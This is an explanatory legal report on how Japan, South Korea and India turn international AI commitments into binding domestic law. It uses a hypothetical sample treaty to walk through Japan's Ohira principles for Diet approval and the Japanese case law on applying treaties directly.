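# Treaty approval and implementation of AI commitments in Japan, South Korea and India

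## What lies between signing an AI agreement and binding a developer

International agreements on artificial intelligence are promises between governments. Companies that train AI models are not parties to them, and break no law by ignoring them unless their own state has turned the promise into a domestic rule. To do that, a government signs a text, secures whatever approval its constitution demands, ratifies, waits for the agreement to take effect, and finds or passes a law under which an agency can give orders to a company. Japan, South Korea and India take these steps in different ways. All three have endorsed international declarations on AI and have companies that train large models, but as of December 2026 no multilateral AI treaty is in force for any of them.

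### A sample agreement

An invented treaty makes the steps easier to follow. Call it the sample agreement, and suppose that Japan, South Korea and India have all signed it. Under its terms each state must ensure that developers on its territory:

- report large training runs to a national agency, which shares the reports with an international body;
- report serious incidents, such as a model escaping its operator's control;
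- train above a set limit only with a permit;
- admit international inspectors to the sites where training takes place.

The agreement measures a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. This is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The compute thresholds for reports and permits are in an annex, which the parties can amend as hardware and methods improve.

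### From signature to a company's duty

A minister or ambassador who signs a treaty normally confirms the text and records the state's intention to join, without yet accepting the duties in it. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the main code of treaty law, a signatory must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join.

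Ratification is the act by which a state that has signed a treaty consents to be bound by it. In treaty law the government ratifies, usually by depositing a document with the body that keeps the treaty's records. Newspapers often use the word for a vote in parliament, but that vote comes earlier, where the constitution requires one. States can also agree that signature alone is enough to bind them, and they conclude many routine agreements that way.

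A treaty's duties begin when it enters into force. The condition for this varies by treaty but is typically a minimum number of ratifications. Each party must then carry out its duties to the others, and under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention it cannot use its own law as an excuse for failing to do so. India has never joined the Vienna Convention, but lawyers generally treat these rules as customary law that applies to all states.

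Suppose that the sample agreement is in force and a laboratory in Seoul trains a model above the limit without a permit. Other parties can protest to the South Korean government or start whatever dispute procedure the agreement contains, but they cannot fine the laboratory. A South Korean agency can fine it only if South Korean law forbids the training run and gives the agency that power. If no South Korean law forbids the run, the state would be in breach of the agreement even though the laboratory had done nothing unlawful.

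How a state closes this gap depends partly on its legal system. In a monist system, a concluded treaty is part of domestic law, so a judge could treat the sample agreement's permit clause as law once the treaty takes effect. In a dualist system, a treaty changes domestic law only through legislation, so a judge could not apply the clause as law until parliament passed an act on training permits. Japan and South Korea are close to the monist model and India to the dualist one, all with qualifications.

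Even in a monist system, a treaty provision is directly applicable only if a court or agency can apply it without further legislation. A clause such as "no person may train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP without a permit from the national agency" might pass that test. "Each party shall take appropriate measures to manage large training runs" would not, because a judge could not tell from it who must do what. Negotiators tend to prefer the open wording because each government wants to keep its own agencies and penalties. The more precise clause still does not specify how a developer applies for a permit or the penalty for training without one.

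Monist states therefore also pass implementing legislation, a statute that gives a treaty's duties effect within the state. An example would be an AI training act that requires developers to notify a ministry thirty days before a large training run. The details usually go into delegated legislation, which is the rules, decrees or orders that the executive makes under powers in a statute. A decree under the training act could set the amount of compute that makes a run large, and the ministry could lower it a year later without a new vote. Where an existing statute contains a wide enough power, a government can issue a decree without passing a new statute, and much of the difference in speed between states depends on whether such a statute exists.

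### What each duty needs from domestic law

To collect reports on training runs, the agency needs a legal power to demand them. The law must also specify whether the owner of the chips, the cloud customer who rents them, or the company that releases the model has to file. The size and timing of a run can be trade secrets, so officials also need confidentiality rules and express permission to pass the reports to an international body.

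Incident reporting requires the same powers, but incidents are unscheduled, and the company may be the only one that knows about them. A developer that reports promptly may be admitting an offence or giving evidence to people who want to sue it. Legislators have to decide whether prosecutors can use the report, and if they decide badly, companies will find reasons to classify their incidents as minor.

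The permit duty requires much more, because it prohibits an otherwise lawful business activity until an official consents to it. The law must therefore name the official, set the criteria and a time limit for decisions, and give a refused applicant a way to appeal. A company might answer a ministry's questions as a courtesy, but it is much less likely to hold back its main product for months voluntarily.

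Domestic inspectors generally need a statute, a warrant or the owner's consent to enter a private building. The inspectors under the sample agreement are agents of an international body, so the host state has to authorise them to act on its soil and settle their immunities and what they may copy. Data centres add a practical difficulty because the owner of the building, the owner of the servers and the developer may be separate companies, each with its own right to object.

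All four duties need penalties, because a duty without one is barely binding. In all three states, fines and prison terms need a clear basis in domestic law, and a treaty that only tells governments to "ensure" compliance does not provide one. A state might therefore start collecting reports under existing powers but still need a new statute before it could punish unlicensed training.

### What the three states have already accepted

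Most of what governments have agreed on AI is in non-binding declarations, codes or memoranda, which create no duties under international law. Governments favour these because they rarely need parliamentary approval and because a state that fails to keep its commitments risks embarrassment rather than a legal claim.

| Commitment | Japan | South Korea | India | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Process principles and code of conduct, October 2023 | Led the work as G7 chair | Supports it through the Friends Group | Supports it through the Friends Group | Non-binding |
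| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | Yes | Yes, as co-host | No | Non-binding |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | Yes | Yes, as co-host | Yes | Non-binding |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI, 2024 | Signed, not ratified | No | No | Binding on its parties once in force; not yet in force |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, as host | Non-binding |
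| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Probably | No | No | Non-binding |

The Hiroshima Process began in 2023, when Japan chaired the G7 group of rich democracies. It produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, which a wider group of governments, the Friends Group, also supports. Since 2025 companies have been able to file public reports with the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, on how they follow the code, and several Japanese firms have done so. This is the closest existing practice to the reporting duties in the sample agreement, but it is voluntary.

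The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced a declaration by a small group of leaders and a broader statement by ministers, which India also joined. Sixteen companies also made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises to publish how they would handle severe risks. Two of them, Naver and Samsung Electronics, were South Korean, and none was Japanese or Indian. Many more states joined the New Delhi declaration, which dealt mainly with access to AI and its use for development, through voluntary initiatives.

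Only the Council of Europe Framework Convention is a treaty in the full sense. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes it as legally binding, open to non-European states and applicable to the whole life cycle of AI systems. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and contains no compute threshold, training permit or international inspection. The Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including Japan, which signed on 11 February 2025. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

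With one ratification, the convention cannot yet be in force, because it needs five, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, followed by a three-month waiting period. Non-European states that helped to draft the convention could sign it from the start. Data Phoenix, a technology newsletter, counts Japan among these but neither South Korea nor India. States outside that group, including South Korea and India, can accede only by invitation, and only after the convention enters into force.

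The convention also shows that a binding treaty can leave parties much discretion over companies. Article 3 requires each party to address risks from private actors, but lets it choose between applying the convention's principles to them and taking "other appropriate measures". The declarations reproduced on Overheid.nl differ on this choice. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, Ukraine opted for other measures, and the European Union will reach companies through its AI Act, which it had already passed. Japan had made no declaration by October 2026. If it ratifies, Japanese developers will still need to consult Japanese law to learn what they must do.

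In one of two further declarations in the autumn of 2026, leaders of more than twenty countries called on 21 September for human control of the most advanced models, safety tests before release and a study of an international oversight mechanism. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* named India, South Korea and Japan among the states that had not signed, but cautioned that not signing does not necessarily mean opposition.

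The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. Neither of the two government lists of signatories includes South Korea or India, and the lists conflict on Japan. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, without Japan, and Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) lists the same six. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi took part online, according to the Jiji Press report *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), which does not say whether she signed. Ziegler's *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (2026)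 reported on 11 November that she had not.

The Dutch list deserves more weight because it is later, and the Canadian page carried a notice that the statement was still open to new endorsements. Japan most likely joined within a day. However, the Dutch list omits Sakana AI, a Tokyo company on the Canadian list, and a copying error could explain both that omission and Japan's addition.

The Paris Call touches on parts of the sample agreement. Its signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training, and to supporting outside evaluation "where appropriate". The declaration does not require permits or give inspectors a right of entry. Its published versions differ on whether the consensus included verification. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026)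 and the Dutch text list it among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian text leaves it out. Stanciuc reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His call is not binding, and a year is short for a treaty. The Council of Europe adopted its AI convention in May 2024, and in October 2026 it was still four ratifications short of entering into force.

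### The developers

Japan's main developers of large models include the telecommunications groups NTT and SoftBank, the electronics companies NEC and Fujitsu, and two younger Tokyo firms, Preferred Networks and Sakana AI. South Korea's include Naver, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Kakao, Samsung Electronics and the start-up Upstage. In August 2025 the South Korean government picked five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI, for a state-backed programme to build national models. India has Sarvam AI in Bengaluru, Krutrim, and BharatGen, a publicly funded consortium centred on the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. Sarvam trains its models with subsidised computing power from the government's IndiaAI Mission. Such support gives ministries some leverage before any statute exists, because they can write reporting duties into the contracts.

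Whether the sample agreement would affect these companies depends on its annex. Training the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation takes about one-seventeenth of the compute needed to reach a 10²⁶ FLOP reporting threshold, so a threshold chosen for the largest American laboratories could leave many domestic developers with nothing to report. Those American laboratories have customers in all three countries but do most of their training elsewhere. The sample agreement covers developers on each state's territory, so the states where that training takes place would be responsible for overseeing it.

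## Deciding whether an AI agreement needs the Diet's approval in Japan

Japan's Cabinet could sign the sample agreement on its own authority, but it would need approval from the Diet, the national parliament, before ratifying it. The permit duty alone would require a vote. A weaker agreement that Japan could carry out with powers and money the Diet had already granted would need only a Cabinet decision. The test for whether an agreement needs Diet approval comes from a foreign minister's 1974 statement to a parliamentary committee, not from the Constitution or a statute.

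### The constitutional rules

Whether an international agreement needs the Diet's approval depends on which of two clauses in Article 73 of the Constitution the Cabinet uses to conclude it. Article 73(2) makes the Cabinet responsible for managing foreign affairs. Article 73(3) makes it responsible for concluding treaties, with "prior or, depending on circumstances, subsequent approval of the Diet", in the English text given in the *Compilation of Constitutional and Legislative Provisions on Treaty Practice of Japan* by BIICL and CIL, law institutes in London and Singapore. Successive governments have read "treaties" as covering only some international agreements. They conclude the rest, which they call administrative agreements, under Article 73(2) as ordinary diplomatic business. Administrative agreements legally bind Japan, whereas commitments such as the Hiroshima Process code are non-binding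 and fall outside both clauses.

Article 61 settles disagreements between the two houses of the Diet over treaties by applying the budget rule in Article 60(2). The decision of the House of Representatives, the lower house, becomes the decision of the Diet if the House of Councillors, the upper house, decides differently and a joint committee of both houses cannot agree. The same happens if the upper house takes no final action within 30 days of receiving the treaty from the lower house, not counting recess. Unlike the budget, a treaty does not have to go to the lower house first. But submitting it to the upper house first would not start the 30-day period, which begins only when the upper house receives a text that the lower house has passed.

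The rule matters when a government lacks an upper-house majority. In April 2026 the Liberal Democratic Party and its coalition partner were four seats short of a majority there and needed votes from a small party and unaffiliated members to pass the budget, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Diet Passes FY 2026 Govt Budget* (2026). Opposition parties can also vote for treaties. Jiji Press' *Japan Ratifies ACSAs with Philippines, Others* (2026) reported that two of them, the Constitutional Democratic Party and Komeito, helped the upper house approve three defence supply agreements in June.

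This shortcut does not apply to ordinary legislation. Under Article 59, if the upper house rejects a bill, the lower house can enact it only by passing it again with the votes of two-thirds of the members present. If the upper house does not act, the lower house can treat the delay as a rejection after 60 days. A government could therefore win approval for the sample agreement with a simple majority in the lower house and then fail to pass the act on training permits that Japan would need in order to comply.

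### The Ohira principles

On 20 February 1974 Foreign Minister Masayoshi Ohira told a lower-house committee which agreements the government would submit for approval. His statement is in the House of Representatives Foreign Affairs Committee's *外務委員会議録* (1974), the committee's minutes. In the previous session the committee had asked the ministry to review its handling of exchanges of notes, the paired diplomatic letters that governments often use in place of a formal treaty. Japan still applies Ohira's answer, known as the Ohira principles, and restated it in English on 18 August 2026 in its reply to a questionnaire, the Council of Europe's *Treaties not requiring parliamentary approval* (2026). An agreement needs the Diet's approval if it belongs to any of three categories:

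1. Legal matters: to carry out the agreement, Japan must enact new legislation, amend existing legislation or maintain existing legislation.
2. Financial matters: the agreement imposes financial obligations other than those in a budget that the Diet has approved or is to approve.
3. Political importance: the agreement falls under neither of the other headings, but it is politically important in the sense that it lays down "the basic relations among countries", and it requires ratification for that reason.

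Ohira based the legal category on Article 41 of the Constitution, which makes the Diet the sole law-making organ of the state. He also placed transfers of territory or administrative rights in this category, because they affect sovereignty as a whole, including the power to legislate. For the financial category he cited Article 85, under which the state can spend money or take on debt only with the Diet's consent. He based the political category on the diplomatic custom that states treat ratification as the most serious way to accept an agreement and reserve it for texts they consider important. An agreement that takes effect on signature therefore falls outside the political category, however important it is.

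Everything else is an administrative agreement, which Ohira defined as one the government can carry out within treaties the Diet has approved, existing domestic law or the approved budget. The document's title and form are irrelevant. He told the committee that most administrative agreements are exchanges of notes, but that an exchange of notes whose content met the test would still have to go to the Diet.

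The words "maintain existing legislation" cover agreements that require no new law. Suppose the Diet had already passed an act requiring permits for large training runs, and Japan then joined the sample agreement. Japan would not need a new bill, but the Diet could no longer repeal the act without putting Japan in breach, as it could have done before Japan joined. If the Cabinet could join alone, it could restrict future parliaments' freedom to change their own statute, which is why Ohira included such agreements among those that need the Diet's approval.

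Administrative agreements also rely on existing law, so whether an agreement needs the Diet's approval depends on what Japan has promised about that law. A ministry might agree to share reports on training runs "to the extent that its laws permit". If the Diet later abolished the reporting duty, the ministry would have nothing to share, but Japan would not have broken its promise. If Japan had instead promised that developers would file reports, it would have to keep the law in place, and the agreement would need the Diet's approval.

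### Where the test came from

*日本国憲法の国会承認条約の範囲をめぐる政府見解の源流に関する一考察*, Ebara's (頴原) study of the origins of the government's position, found that officials had considered listing in the Constitution the kinds of treaties that would need parliamentary consent. Under the previous constitution, the emperor concluded treaties without parliament's involvement. In November 1945 the Foreign Ministry proposed requiring consent for treaties on legislative matters, treaties that imposed financial burdens, and others such as commercial treaties. The American occupation authorities then supplied a draft constitution that contained no list. The ministry pressed for one in March 1946, but the Cabinet's legal officials preferred to leave the matter to practice, and the ministry dropped the request in April.

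A statute could have filled the gap, but in June 1946 someone wrote in the margin of a ministry draft that such a statute would be unconstitutional because it would restrict a power that the Constitution gave the Diet without limits. Ebara could not establish how many officials shared this view, but no statute followed.

Practice was unsettled for years. The first treaty Japan joined under the new Constitution, the Universal Postal Convention, went to the Diet in 1948, partly because it required Japan to pay contributions and affected postal charges. In 1950 the head of the ministry's Treaties Bureau, Kumao Nishimura, told a committee that even minor agreements needed approval, a much broader reading than Ohira's. He thought the words "subsequent approval" let the Cabinet seek approval afterwards if it had an unavoidable reason.

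Another scholar, Makoto Oishi, traced the 1974 test to the ministry's proposal of March 1946, which also had three categories. Ebara doubts this, because the early lists borrowed from foreign constitutions, while Ohira argued from the Diet's powers under Japan's constitution. Ebara sees a ministry memorandum of August 1952 as a more likely source. In it, the ministry listed no categories but argued that any reading of Article 73(3) had to take account of the Diet's powers over legislation and the budget. This account fits Ohira's reasoning better, at least for the legal and financial categories. It also explains why a technical annex can need the Diet's approval when a declaration by heads of government does not.

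### From negotiation to ratification

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs negotiates the text and decides which kind of agreement it is. If the text needs the Diet's approval, the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the government's legal reviewer, examines it before signature, partly to check that it is consistent with Japanese law. The Cabinet then makes separate decisions to sign the treaty and to submit it to the Diet.

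Mori (2019), a former director of the ministry's Treaties Division, describes the parliamentary stage from experience in *The Current Practice of Making and Applying International Agreements in Japan*. Officials explain a treaty to both ruling and opposition parties in advance, and the Diet may handle several treaties together. Any bills to implement the treaty are separate from the request for approval.

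Such bills can pass long before the treaty takes effect. *日本における国際文書の国内実施* (2024), an article on how Japan carries out nonproliferation agreements, gives the example of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Japan amended its nuclear law for that treaty in 1997, but the amendment has still not taken effect because the treaty has never entered into force. An act on AI training permits could contain a similar clause delaying its start until the sample agreement took effect. Japanese developers would then not need permits years before their competitors did, but if the agreement stalled, they would not need permits at all.

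Once the Diet has approved a treaty, the Cabinet can complete its conclusion. If it does so by ratification, the Emperor ceremonially attests the instrument on the Cabinet's advice, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs delivers it to the treaty's depositary. In July 2026, the ministry announced that Japan had deposited its instruments of ratification for two October 2016 amendments to the main civil aviation treaty (*Deposit of the Instruments of Ratification of the Protocols*, 2026).

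Bilateral treaties always go through two Cabinet decisions, one on signing and one on submission to the Diet. Multilateral treaties that require signature follow much the same procedure, as Japan explained in its reply to the Council of Europe. For a multilateral treaty that Japan can join without signing, the Cabinet only has to decide on submission to the Diet. Japan has signed the sample agreement, so the Cabinet would already have decided on signing and would still have to decide on submission.

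An administrative agreement requires far fewer steps than a treaty that needs the Diet's approval. The ministry consults the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the Cabinet makes one decision to conclude the agreement, and an official signs it. The agreement can enter into force the same day, which is practically impossible for a treaty that has to go to the Diet. The government publishes both administrative agreements and Diet-approved treaties in the official gazette, but it generally registers only the treaties with the United Nations.

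A government that wants to act quickly might consider provisional application, which means carrying out a treaty before it enters into force. Japan allows this for a treaty that needs the Diet's approval if the treaty provides for it, and only within laws, treaties and budgets that the Diet has already approved. There were precedents by 1974, when Ohira recalled the case of an international cocoa agreement and repeated a promise to report promptly to the committee whenever the government had to apply such commodity agreements before the Diet had voted. Under the sample agreement, the government could immediately pass on information that it lawfully held and was free to share, but it could not start demanding reports or refusing permits.

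### Classifying the sample agreement

All four duties fall into the legal category. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 gives officials no power to compel reports, withhold permission for a training run or admit foreign inspectors against a developer's wishes. The Cabinet cannot create the penalties by Cabinet order either, because Article 73(6) of the Constitution forbids penal provisions in such orders unless a statute authorises them.

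| Duty | Why it needs approval | What an administrative agreement could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Report large training runs | New law to compel reports, protect trade secrets and permit transfer abroad | Passing on information that developers volunteer and agree to share |
| Report serious incidents | New law on who must report and how prosecutors may use the reports | Warnings between agencies, within existing confidentiality rules |
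| Train above the limit only with a permit | New law to prohibit unlicensed training and punish it | Nothing equivalent; officials could promise to urge restraint |
| Admit international inspectors | New law on entry, copying of data and immunities | Visits that developers accept voluntarily, without special immunities |

The financial category could also apply if the international body that received the reports charged its members annual contributions, because Japan would then take on an obligation that the existing budget might not cover. The political category would not apply, because it covers only agreements outside the other two.

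The Diet approves a treaty as a whole, so a single permit clause would require a vote on the entire sample agreement, including parts that the Cabinet could have concluded alone. To start earlier, negotiators could put voluntary reports and warnings in a short administrative agreement that takes effect on signature, and leave the permit and inspection duties for a separate treaty that needs the Diet's approval. The administrative agreement would bind the Japanese government to share information, but developers would not have to provide any.

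Later changes to the annex may also need the Diet's approval. For example, the parties might halve the training compute threshold above which a developer needs a permit. If the Diet had approved the agreement with its amendment procedure, and Japan's permit act left the threshold to a Cabinet order, the government could probably accept the change as an administrative agreement. If the act itself set the threshold, the change would require new legislation and therefore fresh approval. Ohira described a similar arrangement in Japan's nuclear trade agreement with the United States, which set a ceiling on supplies of enriched uranium that the two governments could change by an exchange of notes. The government had promised to report any such change to the committee's directors, but did not offer them a vote.

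### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention almost certainly needs the Diet's approval too. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *人工知能と人権、民主主義及び法の支配に関する欧州評議会枠組条約（仮称）* (2025), a one-page outline, lists each party's obligations. A party must adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must ensure that people whose rights an AI system has violated can complain to a competent authority. It must also create or designate an independent oversight mechanism with the necessary powers, expertise and resources.

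The government might conclude that existing laws on privacy, discrimination and administrative appeals already meet these duties. The agreement would then commit Japan to keeping those laws or equivalent ones, which is enough to place it in the legal category. Japan would also need new legislation if existing bodies lacked the powers for the oversight role.

If Japan chose "other appropriate measures" for private companies under Article 3, it would have more room to use guidelines and would need less legislation. The convention would still need the Diet's approval, because it would still apply to public authorities and to private bodies acting for them.

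The political category is a weaker basis for submitting the convention to the Diet. Ohira meant it for agreements so important that the parties insist on ratification, but the convention also lets states join by acceptance or approval.

### Who applies the test

The Foreign Ministry itself classifies the agreements it negotiates. In *憲法と行政協定（一）*, a study of administrative agreements under the Constitution, Tomii (富井) accepts that sending every agreement to the Diet would be inefficient. But Tomii notes that Japan must observe administrative agreements just as it must observe treaties, and asks whether the Cabinet could therefore skip the parliamentary procedure whenever it liked. The only barrier to its doing so is the government's own 1974 statement.

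Diet member Ishino raised the same problem two weeks after Ohira spoke, in a committee exchange that Hamamoto (濵本, 2001) reproduces in teaching materials. Ishino feared that the government might exceed its powers in good faith. Japan would then owe another state a duty that the Diet had never accepted and might oppose. Ishino wanted the ministry to consult the committee before concluding doubtful agreements.

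Matsunaga, answering for the Treaties Bureau, replied that the situation could hardly arise. The bureau treated a text as an administrative agreement only after checking strictly that a law, treaty or budget gave the government the necessary authority. Because the government already had the power to do what it promised, it would not default. If Diet members objected strongly to an agreement, the government could deal with that politically.

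This defence assumes that the bureau has classified the agreement correctly, which was the point in dispute. The political category leaves even more to officials. In interviews that Hisakazu Fujita published in 1988, also in Hamamoto, the ministry said that the executive alone judges whether an agreement belongs in that category. It accepted one limit, which was that other states had to consider the agreement important. The Japanese government's own opinion was not enough. Negotiators also help decide whether a text requires ratification, and the political category can apply only to texts that do.

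Ohira promised to inform the Diet of some administrative agreements that it would not vote on. The government would continue to submit, for reference, any that supplemented a treaty under debate. It would also send the committee important agreements made later to carry out an approved treaty, as soon as possible after concluding them. The promise would not cover a free-standing administrative agreement on AI, so the Diet might first learn of one from the official gazette.

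Mori views the system more favourably, calling the Ohira formula extremely well crafted, but sees growing pressure on it as foreign affairs cover more subjects and governments want agreements sooner. AI would add to that pressure, since a threshold can become outdated within a year. Wrongly classifying an agreement poses limited danger to developers, because an administrative agreement cannot create the penalties that a permit system needs.

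## What a treaty does in Japanese courts

Once the Diet approves the sample agreement and the Cabinet ratifies it, the agreement becomes part of Japanese law and outranks ordinary statutes. A Japanese judge still could not fine a developer for exceeding the training limit, because a criminal penalty has to come from a statute. Courts also apply a treaty clause directly only if it is complete enough to decide a case by itself. The government usually avoids these problems by changing domestic law before ratifying a treaty.

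### A treaty's rank

Article 98(2) of the Constitution reads: "The treaties concluded by Japan and established laws of nations shall be faithfully observed." Under the prevailing view, summarised in *International Human Rights Law in Constitutional Cases* (Matsuda 2025), this clause gives treaties and customary international law effect within Japan, below the Constitution and above statutes. Once the Emperor promulgates a treaty on the Cabinet's advice, it becomes domestic law without any further act.

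In its August 2026 reply to the Council of Europe, Japan stated that Article 98 also covers administrative agreements. Since such agreements must stay within existing law, only a treaty that the Diet has approved could realistically override a statute.

Japan treated treaties as domestic law long before the present Constitution. In 1906 the Dutch government asked how treaties acquired legal force in Japan, and *Treaties and the Constitution* (Sato, 1968) quotes the reply. A treaty became law when the Emperor promulgated it, even if it dealt with matters that normally required legislation, and it automatically changed any contrary laws. But if the parties had promised in the treaty to supplement their own laws, each had to legislate. The sample agreement is such a promise, since it obliges each state to "ensure" that its developers do certain things.

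The American draft of the 1946 Constitution followed the United States in making treaties part of the "supreme law of the nation". The lower house replaced those words with the present clause. Nishimura, the former Treaties Bureau head, later testified that one purpose of the clause was to recognise that treaties are valid in domestic law.

The new wording left open whether a treaty could override the Constitution, and scholars disagreed. Those who thought it could relied on the duty to observe treaties faithfully and on the Constitution's commitment to international cooperation. They also noted that Article 81, which lets the Supreme Court review laws, orders, regulations and official acts, does not mention treaties. Their opponents replied that this would let a government change the Constitution by treaty. An amendment needs two-thirds of all members in both houses and a referendum, whereas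 a treaty can pass with a simple majority in the lower house. Sato sides with the opponents and adds that the omission from Article 81 proves little, because the drafters might have wanted the Cabinet and the Diet to judge whether treaties were constitutional.

In the Sunagawa case of 1959, the Supreme Court considered whether courts can review a treaty's constitutionality. Two years earlier, demonstrators had broken down a fence at an American air base while protesting a runway extension, and prosecutors charged seven of them with trespass. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them, finding that the presence of American forces violated Article 9, which renounces war. The Supreme Court reversed the acquittals. It held that the security treaty with the United States was so political, and so important to Japan's existence as a sovereign nation, that courts could not review it unless it was obviously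 unconstitutional.

The judgment implies that courts can review less political treaties and that the Constitution ranks above them, which was also the government's position. A developer could therefore argue that the sample agreement's training limit violates the freedom to choose an occupation, which the courts extend to running a business. The developer would probably lose, because the Supreme Court strikes down economic policy restrictions only when they are clearly and grossly unreasonable.

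### Valid law that a judge cannot apply

A treaty can be valid in Japan without being directly applicable. Two Supreme Court justices, Miyazaki and Uga, explained the difference in a 2021 dissent about the rule that married couples must share a surname. They thought the UN convention on discrimination against women probably gave individuals no directly enforceable rights, but that it still bound the Diet, the executive and the courts. In their view, a treaty must be valid domestically before it can be directly applicable, but its validity does not depend on direct applicability. The majority largely ignored international law, but Matsuda notes that the dissent followed the prevailing academic view on this point.

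When deciding whether a treaty provision is directly applicable, a Japanese court mainly asks whether the parties intended judges to apply it without further legislation and whether it is precise and complete enough for that. The fullest statement of this test comes from a long lawsuit by former prisoners of war.

**The Siberian detainees.** The Soviet Union captured several hundred thousand Japanese soldiers in 1945 and used them as forced labour. In 1981 former prisoners began suing the Japanese government for unpaid wages and compensation for injuries. They relied partly on Articles 66 and 68 of the 1949 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war, which make a prisoner's own state responsible for such payments, and partly on customary law. The Tokyo District Court dismissed the suit in 1989. According to *Developments in 1989*, a digest of Japanese rulings, the court found that the convention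 did not apply retroactively, and all but three of the plaintiffs had come home before it bound both Japan and the Soviet Union. The court also found no such rule in customary law, and said that one would have had to specify who received compensation, how much, by what method and for what period.

The Tokyo High Court dismissed the appeal in March 1993. It gave great weight to the intentions of the states that made a treaty and required the content to be clear, especially where similar domestic institutions already existed. Courts could not apply a provision directly if it omitted the conditions under which a right arose or ended, the procedure for claiming it, or how it fitted with existing law. Ohata and Miura, in *Developments in 1993*, criticised the court for treating direct application by judges as a treaty's only domestic effect, when a treaty can also restrict what legislators and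 officials do. The Supreme Court ended the case in March 1997, holding that the Constitution did not guarantee the prisoners special compensation (The Japan Times, *Siberia prisoners lose damages suit*, 1997).

In the Nishijin Necktie case, silk weavers in Kyoto's Nishijin district challenged a 1976 law under which, in principle, only a public corporation could import raw silk. The law protected Japanese silk farmers but made the weavers pay about twice the world price. The weavers sought about 370 million yen from the state, arguing among other things that the law broke Article 17 of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which regulates state trading.

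The Kyoto District Court rejected the claim in 1984. According to Tezuka (手塚) in *繭糸価格安定法の改正による一元輸入制度と生糸価格安定制度による輸入の規制措置が合憲とされた事例*, a commentary on the case, the court considered the scheme a permitted emergency measure under GATT. The court also reasoned that even if the scheme was not permitted, other member states could demand consultations or retaliate, but the statute would remain valid in Japan. The Supreme Court upheld the result in 1990 in a 25-line judgment, only two sentences of which dealt with GATT. Several lower courts have since refused to apply World Trade Organization agreements directly in disputes over pork tariffs. Tezuka reports that they cited the separation of powers and the need to respect domestic legislation.

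Unlike the weavers, a criminal defendant successfully relied on a treaty in the Tokyo High Court in February 1993. A trial court had convicted the man, a Nigerian, and ordered him to pay the costs, including his interpreter's fees, as the Code of Criminal Procedure allowed. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights promises a defendant who cannot understand the language of the court "the free assistance of an interpreter". The High Court held that this clause was directly applicable and overrode the code, so the man did not have to pay the interpreter's fees. *International Human Rights Law in Japan* (Webster, 2010) describes this as the first Japanese ruling of its kind. The clause stated who was entitled to what, and a judge could apply it by leaving the fees out of the costs order. However, lower courts in Japan are not strictly bound by rulings in other cases,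 so the Urawa District Court could still charge another defendant for an interpreter in 1994.

The weavers and the defendant both claimed that a statute violated a treaty. But the covenant guaranteed rights to individuals, whereas GATT set out commitments between governments and had its own procedure for settling disputes. The sample agreement is more like GATT.

AI commitments also concern private companies, and Japanese courts have been especially cautious about applying treaties to them. In June 1993 the Osaka District Court heard a claim by a Korean resident whom a landlord had rejected because of his nationality. He won damages under domestic law, but the court held that the two main UN human rights covenants had no direct effect between private persons. He had also sued Osaka Prefecture for failing to supervise the estate agents. The court held that the covenants gave the governor no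 power to inspect or regulate the agents. Ohata and Suzuki thought the court should have examined each provision instead of ruling on the covenants as a whole.

### The sample agreement, duty by duty

All four duties in the sample agreement would probably fail the first part of the test. "Each state must ensure" is an instruction to governments, which suggests that the parties expected national legislation. Negotiators could address the duties to developers instead, but most of the duties would still be incomplete.

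A clause requiring developers to report every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP would give a judge a clear threshold, but it would not specify which company had to file the report or by when. The duty to report serious incidents is harder to apply, because a judge would also have to decide which incidents were serious.

The permit clause could be the most precise of the four if it banned training above a stated limit without a permit from the national agency. But nobody could apply for a permit until the Diet created that agency, so applying the clause directly would ban all such training instead of licensing it. A court that follows the Tokyo High Court's 1993 reasoning would look for criteria, a procedure and a link to existing institutions, and would find none.

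The inspection duty has the same defect as the claim against Osaka Prefecture, because a promise to admit inspectors does not give any Japanese official the power to make a company let them in. A judge would be more likely to apply a supplementary clause giving inspectors immunity from lawsuits, since that would only require dismissing the case.

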